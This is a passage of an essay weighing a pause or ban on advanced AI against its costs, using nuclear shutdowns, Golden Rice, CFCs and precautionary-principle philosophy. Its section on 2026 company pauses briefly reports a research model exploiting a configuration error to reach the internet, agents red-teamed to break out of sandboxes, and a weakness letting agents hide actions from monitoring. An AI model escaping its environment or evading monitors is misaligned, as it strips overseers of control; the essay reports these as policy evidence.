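Comparing countries also helps reveal excessive caution. In the 1970s, American doctors could see that their British colleagues were already prescribing drugs unavailable in the United States, which is how the "drug lag" became a political issue.

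Both routes are harder for advanced AI. A patient can demand access to a named drug, but nobody can say which treatments a superintelligence would have found. Outsiders may learn some of what a finished system can do even if its developer is holding it back, but if governments forbid anyone to build it, there is no such evidence. If the ban is worldwide, people also can't look to another country to see what they are missing.

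In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay calling for slower AI development, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Because the cure arrived, his family could recognize that finding it sooner might have saved him. If it had never arrived, they would have had no reason to see his death as anything but the natural result of the illness.

People often discover that a delay was excessive only after it ends. Once a drug is approved, the FDA can calculate how many patients it saves each year and infer how many died for lack of it during each year of waiting. During a ban on AI, critics can only forecast what the missing technology would do, and the ban's supporters can dispute those forecasts.

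### How a temporary pause could last

A government could openly adopt a permanent ban if voters came to see advanced AI the way they now see human cloning. It could also extend a temporary ban. Germany's government shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months in March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and that summer parliament voted to close every reactor in the country. Or a government could leave AI legal but set a standard that nobody can meet. If a company has to prove that its system is safe, and the main fear is of systems that hide their intentions, tests may never count as proof, even for a perfectly safe system.

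Bostrom describes how a pause could go on indefinitely even though everyone involved means to end it. People often care far more about what happens now than slightly later, he argues, like someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. When a launch date arrives, those in charge may similarly think "not today", set a new date, and do the same when that date comes.

For example, suppose a launch brings 10 units of danger and upheaval immediately and 15 units of benefit later, and people give anything that isn't immediate half its weight. Launching today looks like a net loss of 2.5 (7.5 − 10), but launching next year looks like a net gain of 2.5 (7.5 − 5) because the harm is now discounted too. So people plan to launch next year, and when next year arrives they face the same calculation again.

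The postponement can also continue even if everyone acts consistently. Bostrom supposes that decision-makers might always come from a group whose own interests favour waiting for decades, such as people who are neither very old nor very sick. By the time they are old, a younger group has taken over with its own reasons to wait.

A pause may also last because ending it looks dangerous. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, a government may fear the rapid progress that lifting the pause would bring and extend it, which makes the eventual jump larger. In an extreme case that Bostrom mentions, the pause ends only because people can run dangerous systems on consumer hardware and nobody can enforce it any longer, whether or not the systems are safe.

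The authorities would have to tighten a ban on AI development over time to keep it effective. The price of a given amount of computing has historically halved about every two or three years. If that continued, a ban that made computing ten times as expensive would lose its effect in roughly seven to ten years. Also restricting chip production would slow the fall in prices, but better algorithms make training cheaper too, and they are harder to prevent because researchers can find them with little equipment and share them as text. Some opponents of a long pause conclude that only a worldwide police state could sustain one.

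Bostrom also warns that a strong system for enforcing a pause could push the world in a more totalitarian direction. A milder worry is that the enforcers would outlast the need for them. An agency with thousands of inspectors, whose only job is to prevent advanced AI, would be the government's main source of expertise on whether to allow it. Like drug regulators, its officials would have an incentive to refuse approval, since nobody would blame them for benefits that never appeared.

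If such a regime became permanent, excessive caution would have produced the kind of lock-in that, according to the correctability reply, comes from haste. Finnveden and colleagues thought an institution could preserve its aims for millions of years because AGI would free it from ageing rulers and disobedient officials. A government that really prevented everyone from building AGI, including itself, would not have that help and would still depend on people. Even so, it might last for generations, and weaker AI could help it watch its citizens. A government that banned advanced AI for everyone else and secretly developed its own would be a greater danger.

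### What happened to other moratoria

Some moratoria have ended quickly. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met the next year at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, and the work resumed under rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted that restriction in 2017.

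Other restrictions, such as bans on cloning humans and on editing genes that children would inherit, show little sign of ending. Nuclear testing has been subject to both temporary and lasting restrictions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In 1963 the same three countries agreed to a treaty that banned all tests except those underground, and it is still in force.

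A lasting restriction is not necessarily a mistake. Few people regard the test-ban treaty as excessive caution, and many who have thought carefully about human cloning want the ban to stay. The examples do show that a pause can end when the people who called it want to resume and know what they have to settle first. The biologists of 1974 wanted to get back to their experiments. Bostrom similarly expects a moratorium that officials adopt for technical reasons to be easier to lift than one that grows out of a mass movement against AI, because such a movement could make the idea of superintelligence disreputable.

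In 2023 one opponent of a long pause estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. This estimate is broader than *s*, the chance in the earlier launch example that a wait never ends, because it includes restrictions that might be lifted after twenty or thirty years. But if most of them proved permanent, the upper end of the range would be high enough to cancel the value of waiting in that example, unless waiting was also very likely to reveal the truth.

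### What competition can end

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. When several developers or countries can build the technology, a pause lasts only if all of them keep waiting.

Suppose that during a pause in AI development, each country able to build advanced AI has a 5% chance each year of deciding to resume. If there is only one country, the pause lasts 20 years on average. If there are ten and they decide independently, the chance that at least one resumes in a given year is about 40%, and the pause lasts about two and a half years on average. If the ten hand the decision to a single international body with the same 5% chance of resuming each year, the average goes back to 20 years.

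How well competition limits an error of caution therefore depends on who pauses. A leading developer that pauses alone can delay the technology only until a rival catches up. If its lead is four months, a needless pause can cause a delay of about four months. Bostrom calls this kind of pause "self-limiting" and thinks it has fewer bad side effects than the others, since it needs neither a regulator nor an enforcement system.

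A national moratorium can last longer than a single developer's pause because domestic rivals have to stop too. Foreign developers can still catch up, and their progress would show voters what benefits they were giving up. Bostrom sees the greatest danger of permanent abandonment in a well-enforced global ban, because development could not continue anywhere. A time-limited agreement could avoid some of this danger. For example, if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, their governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest computing centres were idle. But an end date helps only if the parties don't keep extending it, and parties reluctant to launch could postpone the end date as easily as the launch.

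If competitors reliably end pauses that have gone on too long, they will also tend to end pauses that should continue. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, but not because it had found that the tests were safe. A defender of a global ban can't rely on competition to limit the harm from delay, since the ban would have to suppress competition to protect anyone.

Opponents of a ban often argue both that it would fail, because countries would cheat to gain enormous wealth, and that it might last forever. Both could be true of different bans, but a ban weak enough for countries to evade is unlikely to be permanent. The two arguments can be combined only as a warning that people would respond to the failure of weaker enforcement by building an oppressive system.

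Many supporters of a pause think permanent abandonment is very unlikely, because the reward for resuming would be large and each new generation would have to decide again to forgo it. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually. But even a ban that ended after 60 years would outlast most people who were adults when it began. That would be a limited error on the impersonal view, as long as no other catastrophe struck in the meantime, but on the person-affecting view most of the loss would be irreversible.

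### Nuclear power after Fukushima

We can test these claims against past cases by asking whether people noticed the error, whether they stopped it, and whether they could repair the damage. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its nuclear reactors and burned more imported fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by different amounts because some regions had relied on nuclear power more than others, and in some places they rose by more than a third. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) compares how much electricity people used and how many died in cold weather as prices changed.

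They found that people in regions with larger price rises heated their homes less and that more of them died during very cold spells. An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold just over a quarter of Japan's population. They estimated that the shutdown killed more people than the accident did.

Prices also depended on the world market for oil and gas and on how utilities passed on their costs, so a different energy policy could have prevented some of the deaths while the reactors stayed shut. Judging whether the shutdown was an error also requires comparing its deaths with those from accidents it might have prevented, not just those from the accident that happened, and Japan had just learned that its safety rules were inadequate. However, the estimate leaves out deaths from the additional air pollution, so it may understate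 the harm from the shutdown.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimated how many people died from air pollution because Germany closed nuclear reactors after 2011. They used hourly power plant records and machine learning to estimate how each plant would have run if those reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. A 2019 version estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year and a total cost of about $12 billion a year. The published version gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They concluded that the phase-out would be worthwhile only for someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

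Supporters of the phase-out answer that it was part of a larger plan to expand wind and solar power, and that keeping the reactors might have weakened political support for that plan. The estimate assumes that renewable power would have grown just as much without the phase-out. If fewer wind farms would have been built, the true cost of the phase-out was lower than estimated.

None of these victims can be identified. Statisticians estimated their number years later by comparing what happened with a projection of what would have happened otherwise, much as Peltzman did for missing drugs. They could do this because people already understood nuclear power, coal smoke and cold weather. If nobody had ever used a technology, there would be no plant records from which to estimate what people had lost.

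The two countries differed more in whether they could reverse their shutdowns, though neither could undo the deaths. Japan set up a new regulator, wrote stricter standards and restarted its first reactor under them in August 2015. Most of the 54 reactors it had before the accident remained available to restart, although its utilities had restarted only 14 by the end of 2024. Germany kept its last three reactors running for a few extra months during the energy crisis of 2022 and closed them in April 2023. It has been letting operators dismantle its plants, so a government that changed its mind would have to pay for new ones.

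### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Researchers announced the first version in 2000, and environmental groups campaigned against it.

In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) examined India's delay in approving Golden Rice. Using an option-value model, they calculated that waiting was justified only if the government believed approval would cost at least $199 million a year in addition to the ordinary costs. They treated this sum as a measure of the opposition's power and estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay.

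The calculation shows how large the government's fears would have had to be, but no independent evidence shows that it held them. It also assumes that farmers could have grown the rice from the start. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, argue that critics of the opposition have overlooked the technical problems. The first version contained little beta-carotene. A much richer one followed in 2005, but breeders then had to transfer the trait into local varieties, and some of their lines yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials. Any time breeders needed to produce a usable crop was not lost to excessive caution, so the estimate of 1.4 million is probably too high.

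Many people noticed this delay, and more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a public letter in 2016 urging Greenpeace to end its campaign. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 because it found too little scientific certainty about safety. An error of caution may therefore not end once its critics have published their evidence, since supporters of the caution may dispute the evidence or care about something else.

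### A mistake of haste that people largely corrected

Companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s as safe coolants for refrigerators, and later used them in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the main chemicals, and they have since ended almost 99% of their production and use.

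People took more than forty years to notice that CFCs were dangerous, and governments agreed on a remedy little more than a decade later. Repairing the ozone layer takes longer because CFCs stay in the air for decades. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. That recovery will not restore the health of people who developed skin cancer in the meantime.

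This error of haste was easier to notice and stop than the errors over Golden Rice and Germany's reactors. Its damage grew slowly and scientists could measure it. There were few producers, and they found substitutes. Luck also played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that if industry had chosen similar compounds containing bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine, the world could have faced a catastrophic loss of ozone in the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

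We can't tell from these cases which kind of error is usually easier to correct. A collection of past mistakes omits errors of caution that nobody has discovered, and it can't include a terminal error of haste, because nobody would be left to record it. The cases do rule out the general claim that errors of caution are always easy to reverse and errors of haste never are.

### The company pauses of 2026

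Several AI developers paused some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI wrote that it "did not halt all research" during the pause.

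OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, so outsiders did not know for three weeks that the pause was over.

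It is also hard to say whether the September pause was long enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and the research group Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs. The quick end to the pause shows that OpenAI could reverse its caution, but it may have done so too soon.

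*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. The delay did not follow an incident. It was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

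Anthropic's pause in model training had not ended at the latest report. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gave January as the earliest date pretraining could begin. On 3 December, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) described the pause as ongoing but partial, since smaller-scale research was continuing inside the company. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others.

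*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The newsletter accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-offering documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Outsiders still can't tell how much the delay cost or whether it achieved anything.

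These episodes fit Bostrom's description of a leader's pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A company with such a small lead has a strong reason to resume and can do so without anyone's permission.

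These delays by individual companies are much weaker evidence about a global ban. Each company kept its staff, chips and plans ready, chose its own conditions for resuming, and went on with other work. Its rivals were still training models, so it could see what it was giving up. A global ban would stop those rivals too, and dozens of governments would have to agree to lift it. After ten years, many of the people who knew how to build the systems would have left for other work. Amodei does not regard his company's delay as a small version of such a ban. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that, in the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable".

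Restrictions that have lasted for years, cover nearly every serious competitor and have no end date would be a better guide. The bans on editing inheritable human genes fit that description better than anything OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026.

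## Does the asymmetry justify caution when probabilities are unknown?

The models of when to launch all depend on figures for the danger, and nobody has measured those figures. A defender of caution may therefore want a version of the correctability reply that doesn't depend on them.

Economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people can describe the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein observes in *‘We simply do not know’* that some people seem to see the risk of catastrophe from AI, including human extinction, this way. Several writers have argued that if a possible outcome is final, not knowing its probability is a reason for caution. If they are right, the fifth premise (that what a delay preserves outweighs what it loses) might hold without an estimate of the risk.

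### Giving the worse forecast more weight

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that if one expert predicts a new technology will ruin humanity, another predicts it will bring a golden age, and nobody can tell which is right, people should give more weight to the prediction of ruin. A heading in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, calls this the "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis".

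He had two main reasons. Evolution can tolerate mistakes because it works in small steps, whereas modern technology takes large steps quickly and leaves little time to correct them. He also thought nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. He allowed such a gamble if it was the only way to escape a supreme evil, but not to achieve a supreme good, because people can live without it.

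Jonas's rule clearly forbids a developer from risking extinction to make everyone rich. It gives less guidance if the alternative to launching is also terrible. Someone who expects an engineered pandemic to kill everyone unless a superintelligence prevents it could claim Jonas's exception. Critics of a permanent ban also predict that it would produce a worldwide police state, and the rule doesn't rank one ruinous forecast against another.

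Jonas also thought it unjust to mock alarmists when their warnings don't come true. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, in a passage that the Claremont Review of Books quotes. That is a fair defence of people who called for a pause in 2023. But if a ban follows a warning and no disaster occurs, the warning may have averted the disaster, or there may never have been one to avert. A society that always credits the warning will find it even harder to notice an error of excessive caution.

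### Ruin and repeated risks

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give a mathematical argument for a similar rule. They confine it to ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and leaves it unable to recover. Under their rule, anyone who wants to take a risk of ruin has to show with near-certainty that the action is safe. For local harm, in which they include the risks of small-scale nuclear power, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and cross-breed beyond anyone's control.

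Taleb and colleagues argue for caution partly because small risks accumulate. Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin once has a 99% chance of surviving, but someone who takes it 100 times has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Their own example is a risk of one in ten thousand, which leads to the same 37% after 10,000 exposures. Each exposure can look reasonable on its own. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

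This conclusion doesn't follow if each exposure is sufficiently safer than the one before. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the chance of surviving an unlimited number of exposures is about 98%.

It is also unclear whether building superintelligence means taking the risk once or many times. If the first successful system protects people from all later ones, they face the risk only once, and a 1% risk stays at 1%. Bostrom's timing models treat the launch in roughly this way. If ten developers each launch a system with an independent 1% risk, the chance of surviving all ten launches is about 90%, and every new generation of systems lowers it further. Yudkowsky's argument that there is no second attempt doesn't settle the question, because even if a failed first attempt would be the last, a successful one could be followed by many more.

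By itself, a five-year pause postpones the exposures without reducing their number, so the argument from repetition supports a pause only if people use it to make each launch safer or to reduce the number of launches. A permanent ban removes these exposures but prolongs humanity's exposure to other extinction risks. If those risks total 0.1% each year, humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years is again about 37%. The ruin argument therefore counts against a permanent ban too, unless people can reduce those other risks without superintelligence.

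### Why infinite harm doesn't settle the matter

Taleb and colleagues also argue that probabilities hardly matter when the harm is ruin. Because ruin is permanent, they treat it as an infinite loss. Any chance of an infinite loss, however small, outweighs any finite gain.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss would make a pause pointless. A launch with a 20% risk of extinction and a launch with a 1% risk would both have an infinite expected loss, so five years of safety work that cut the risk from 20% to 1% would achieve nothing by this measure. Waiting also carries some risk of extinction, so its expected loss would be infinite too. A defender of caution can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of extinction instead, but must then estimate them.

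Taleb and colleagues make a more useful argument about doubt. They argue that less reliable forecasts make ruin more likely, even if the average forecast stays the same. This responds to the common objection that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to act on. Suppose the possible effects of a technology follow a bell curve, and the average effect lies three standard deviations above the point of ruin. The chance of ruin is then about 0.1%. If the forecast is half as precise, the standard deviation doubles and the chance rises to nearly 7%. The chance would be higher still with the heavier-tailed distributions that they think describe a highly connected world.

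This argument is a reply to people who find it reassuring that the probabilities are unknown. But the effects of a long ban are also uncertain, so the same argument raises the estimated chance that a ban would have bad results.

Taleb and colleagues prefer removing a dangerous activity to adding a new intervention, because the intervention may have harmful effects of its own. This advice counts against building a superintelligence to defend against pandemics. It also favours a short pause over a permanent ban, because a pause only requires a developer to stop work, whereas a permanent ban would add a worldwide system of inspectors and controls on computer chips.

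### A catastrophe for every precaution

The rule about ruin applies only to "genuine" risks, so somebody has to decide which risks are genuine. In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson divided precautionary principles into three parts: the damage, how much people must know about the link between the activity and the damage, and the remedy. Under what he called the "catastrophe principle", the mere possibility that an activity will cause catastrophic damage is enough to require the remedy.

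Manson objected that one can also imagine a catastrophe for every remedy. For example, if governments must ban superintelligence because it might kill everyone, they must also not ban it, because a ban might lead to a nuclear war over a suspected secret data centre. Sunstein's complaint that strict precaution forbids every option relied on real risks, such as coal smoke and untreated disease, but Manson's objection works even if the risk on one side is imaginary.

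He compared this to a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because heaven would be infinitely good. The reply is that some other god might punish that belief. If bare possibilities count as reasons, there are too many of them, and they support opposite choices.

Taleb and colleagues argue that scratching one's nose won't set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth, because life has already survived trillions of small disturbances. But that record gives no comparable assurance about a war over an AI ban or a system more intelligent than its makers, so people need another way to tell which possibilities should affect a decision.

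### Is the opposite possibility just as plausible?

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, proposes two tests. He was writing about nanotechnology. Its supporters promised new cures and cheap solar energy, its critics feared machines that would replace humanity, and nobody could assign meaningful probabilities to either set of outcomes.

One test is whether a technology that could cause a harm could also have an opposite effect that is at least as important and no less plausible. Hansson gives the example of insect-sized flying robots, which might carry out attacks but might also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. If people can't say which effect is more plausible, the mere possibility of attacks is no reason to stop the research. Hansson notes that equally strong possibilities only cancel each other, so they don't show that anyone should build the robots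 either.

Superintelligence might cause human extinction, but it might also prevent it, for example by stopping an engineered pandemic. If people have no idea which is more plausible, the mere possibility that it causes extinction can't justify a permanent ban. The possibility that it prevents extinction is a much weaker objection to a five-year pause, because a superintelligence that arrives five years late could still prevent later pandemics. The objection applies only to catastrophes that happen during the pause and that only a superintelligence would have prevented.

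The other test is whether the same effect might come about without the technology. Supporters of nanotechnology said it might provide cheap ways to remove salt from seawater. Hansson replied that biotechnology might do so first, so this hope was a reason to fund research in general, and a reason to favour nanotechnology in particular only if somebody had a credible outline of how it would work.

The hope that superintelligence will cure ageing is open to a similar objection, since other medical research might succeed. Some fears about AI also fail this test. Any valuable new technology might widen the gap between rich and poor, so that possibility is no special reason to delay AI. The fear of losing control to a system that can outwit everyone who tries to correct it passes the test, because that danger is specific to very capable AI.

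Hansson also mentions signs that a possibility deserves serious attention, including novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems in balance. Superintelligence has all of these, and a permanent worldwide ban has most of them. A five-year pause is limited in time, provided it is not extended indefinitely.

### Can the precaution pass its own test?

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers Manson by requiring precautions to be proportionate. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this means they must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also forbid it, and efficient if it does the job at the lowest cost.

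If the principle forbids anything that could cause an existential catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism, whether it allows a five-year pause depends on the pause's design. If one careful developer pauses alone, a reckless rival could launch first and plausibly cause a catastrophe. An agreement among all the leading developers would largely remove that risk. But if computing power kept growing during the pause, it could end in a dangerous rush, so the agreement might also have to limit chips.

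A permanent ban is harder to defend by the same standard. It would leave humanity exposed to other dangers for centuries, and the regime that enforced it could become a lasting tyranny. A supporter of the ban could exclude these dangers from consideration by requiring stronger evidence than a plausible mechanism, but that requirement might exclude extinction by AI too, since nobody has observed it.

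The result depends even more on which kind of harm the principle covers. If it applies to any policy that could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths, it rules out the pause, since that many people would die during the five years and a successful launch might have saved most of them. The principle allows the pause only if it is limited to catastrophes that leave nobody able to recover. Defenders of the correctability reply have a reason to limit it this way, but someone who takes the person-affecting view doesn't, because dying is no better for the person who dies if humanity survives.

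A pause that governments can renew is generally more efficient than a permanent ban, because renewing it could give as much protection without giving up the benefits forever. A ban would be better if no amount of waiting could make a launch safe, or if governments would probably fail to renew the pause when they should.

### Buying an option and avoiding the worst case

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) offers one principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. This turns the economists' concept of option value into a rule for regulators.

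A five-year pause in AI development could keep the choice open until more is known, but it would mean losing benefits in the meantime. Governments could also keep the choice open without a pause by tracking advanced chips and preparing to halt large training runs. This reasoning doesn't support a permanent ban, because a ban would settle the question before the information arrives.

Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses; politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later; and an unknown probability differs from a known one. The principle could support a permanent ban as well as a pause.

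He qualifies the first principle with his usual warning that regulation itself can cause irreversible harm, and the second with a warning that eliminating the worst case can create far more serious problems than it solves. The lasting harm from a pause is mainly the deaths in the meantime, while a ban could also mean permanently losing everything the technology offered.

Sunstein argues in *Averting Catastrophe* that officials may sometimes need to follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks this may be necessary when they lack important information and the worst case would be catastrophic.

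### When the worst case should decide

Maximin would be absurd as a general rule. Someone who followed it would never cross a street to collect a prize, because a car might hit them. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when it is reasonable. He took three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice and added a fourth to exclude fanciful threats:

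- the people deciding have no reliable probabilities;
- they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Few people on either side would deny that extinction is unacceptable, and many critics of delay would agree that there are no reliable probabilities. Some deny that extinction by AI is realistic. People who accept all three points can still reject the cautious option because they care a great deal about what it gives up.

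Two of Hansson's examples show why this condition matters. In the first, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should listen. In the second, someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to diseased organs, because the devices might prove toxic years later. Hansson finds this warning much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments. Both warnings rest on a mere possibility, but the visitor gives up nothing of value by putting the pistol down.

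A five-year pause, unlike a permanent ban, may well satisfy the condition on gains in Gardiner's principle, since most of the benefits remain available afterwards. But maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes, gives no reason to prefer the pause, because the worst outcome is extinction whether the launch happens now or in five years. The pause improves the worst case only if nobody will launch until extinction is no longer a realistic outcome, and a pause with that condition might never end.

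A permanent ban removes the risk of extinction from superintelligence but not from other causes. It also gives up all the potential gains, so it satisfies the condition only for people who place little value on them.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture good precaution better than a single principle. A ship's captain in fog, for example, can slow down, post a lookout and keep enough room to turn, instead of either going full speed or staying in port. AI developers likewise have options between launching and stopping, though these help only if an early warning leaves time to act.

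Another approach gives the worst case extra weight but still considers other outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to unknown probabilities from aversion to risk, which can lead someone to emphasize bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. It argues that risk aversion is the better foundation for the precautionary principle.

Giving extra weight to the worst outcome favours delay only if the worst result of haste is worse than the worst result of delay. A seventy-year-old who cares only about living to see the new medicine would find dying during the wait and dying when the AI is launched equally bad, so the extra weight gives her no reason to prefer either haste or delay. For someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than their own death, it favours delay.

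### How small must the losses be?

The condition on forgone gains also shows when caution can be justified without a precise estimate of the danger. If a delay gives up almost nothing compared with what is at risk, even a tiny reduction in the danger justifies it. If it gives up more, whether the delay is justified depends on how much it reduces the danger.

The earlier figures give the reduction in launch risk that would justify a five-year pause. The reduction needed depends on the starting risk, but it never exceeds the amounts in the table.

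| Loss from a five-year pause | Reduction in launch risk that is always enough |
|---|---|
| Five years of a billion-year future | 1 in 200 million |
| Extinction from natural causes during the pause | About 1 in 170,000 |
| Extinction from any other cause, at 0.1% a year | 0.5 percentage points |
| Deaths of 4% of people now alive | 4.2 percentage points |

The first three rows are based on the impersonal view. Someone who worries only about the first two losses can support the pause while knowing very little about AI. They need some reason to think that waiting reduces the risk rather than increases it, but almost any reduction is enough.

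The last row uses the person-affecting view, which judges a launch by whether the average person is more likely to be alive after it. The result depends on whether five years of safety work would reduce the risk by one percentage point or by ten, which nobody knows. If the starting risk is below 4%, the benefits of the pause can't outweigh its harms on this view, however well people use the time. The third row lies in between, and the requirement there rises in proportion to the background danger.

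The impersonal view supports a pause but counts against a permanent ban. If a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction continued under the ban, humanity would last about another 1,000 years on average. A launch with a one-in-a-million chance of securing a billion years would give the same average. Few people would choose by that calculation, but anyone who justifies a pause by the enormous value of the future has to explain why that value doesn't count against a ban. On the person-affecting view, a ban beats a launch only if the risk from launching is above Bostrom's limit of 97%, or 33% with modest medical gains. Someone who claims to know nothing about the probabilities can't also claim that the risk is above either limit.

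Defenders and critics of delay thus disagree most about what people give up by waiting. Taleb and colleagues call the fear of famine without genetically modified crops a "red herring", and compare acting on it to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. Bostrom rejects that comparison for superintelligence, likening its development to risky surgery on a dying patient rather than a gamble by a healthy person.

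Taleb and colleagues oppose genetically modified crops because of the risk of ruin, but they also address the benefits that would be lost. They argue that poor policy causes hunger, that the corn the United States burns as ethanol could feed two thirds of a billion people, and that people can get the vitamin A in Golden Rice from other sources. If they are right, refusing the crops need not leave anyone hungry. A defender of a long delay in AI must similarly argue that medical research without superintelligence will prevent most of the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. A defender of a five-year pause can concede that it won't, but must then justify the pause to the people who would die before it ended.
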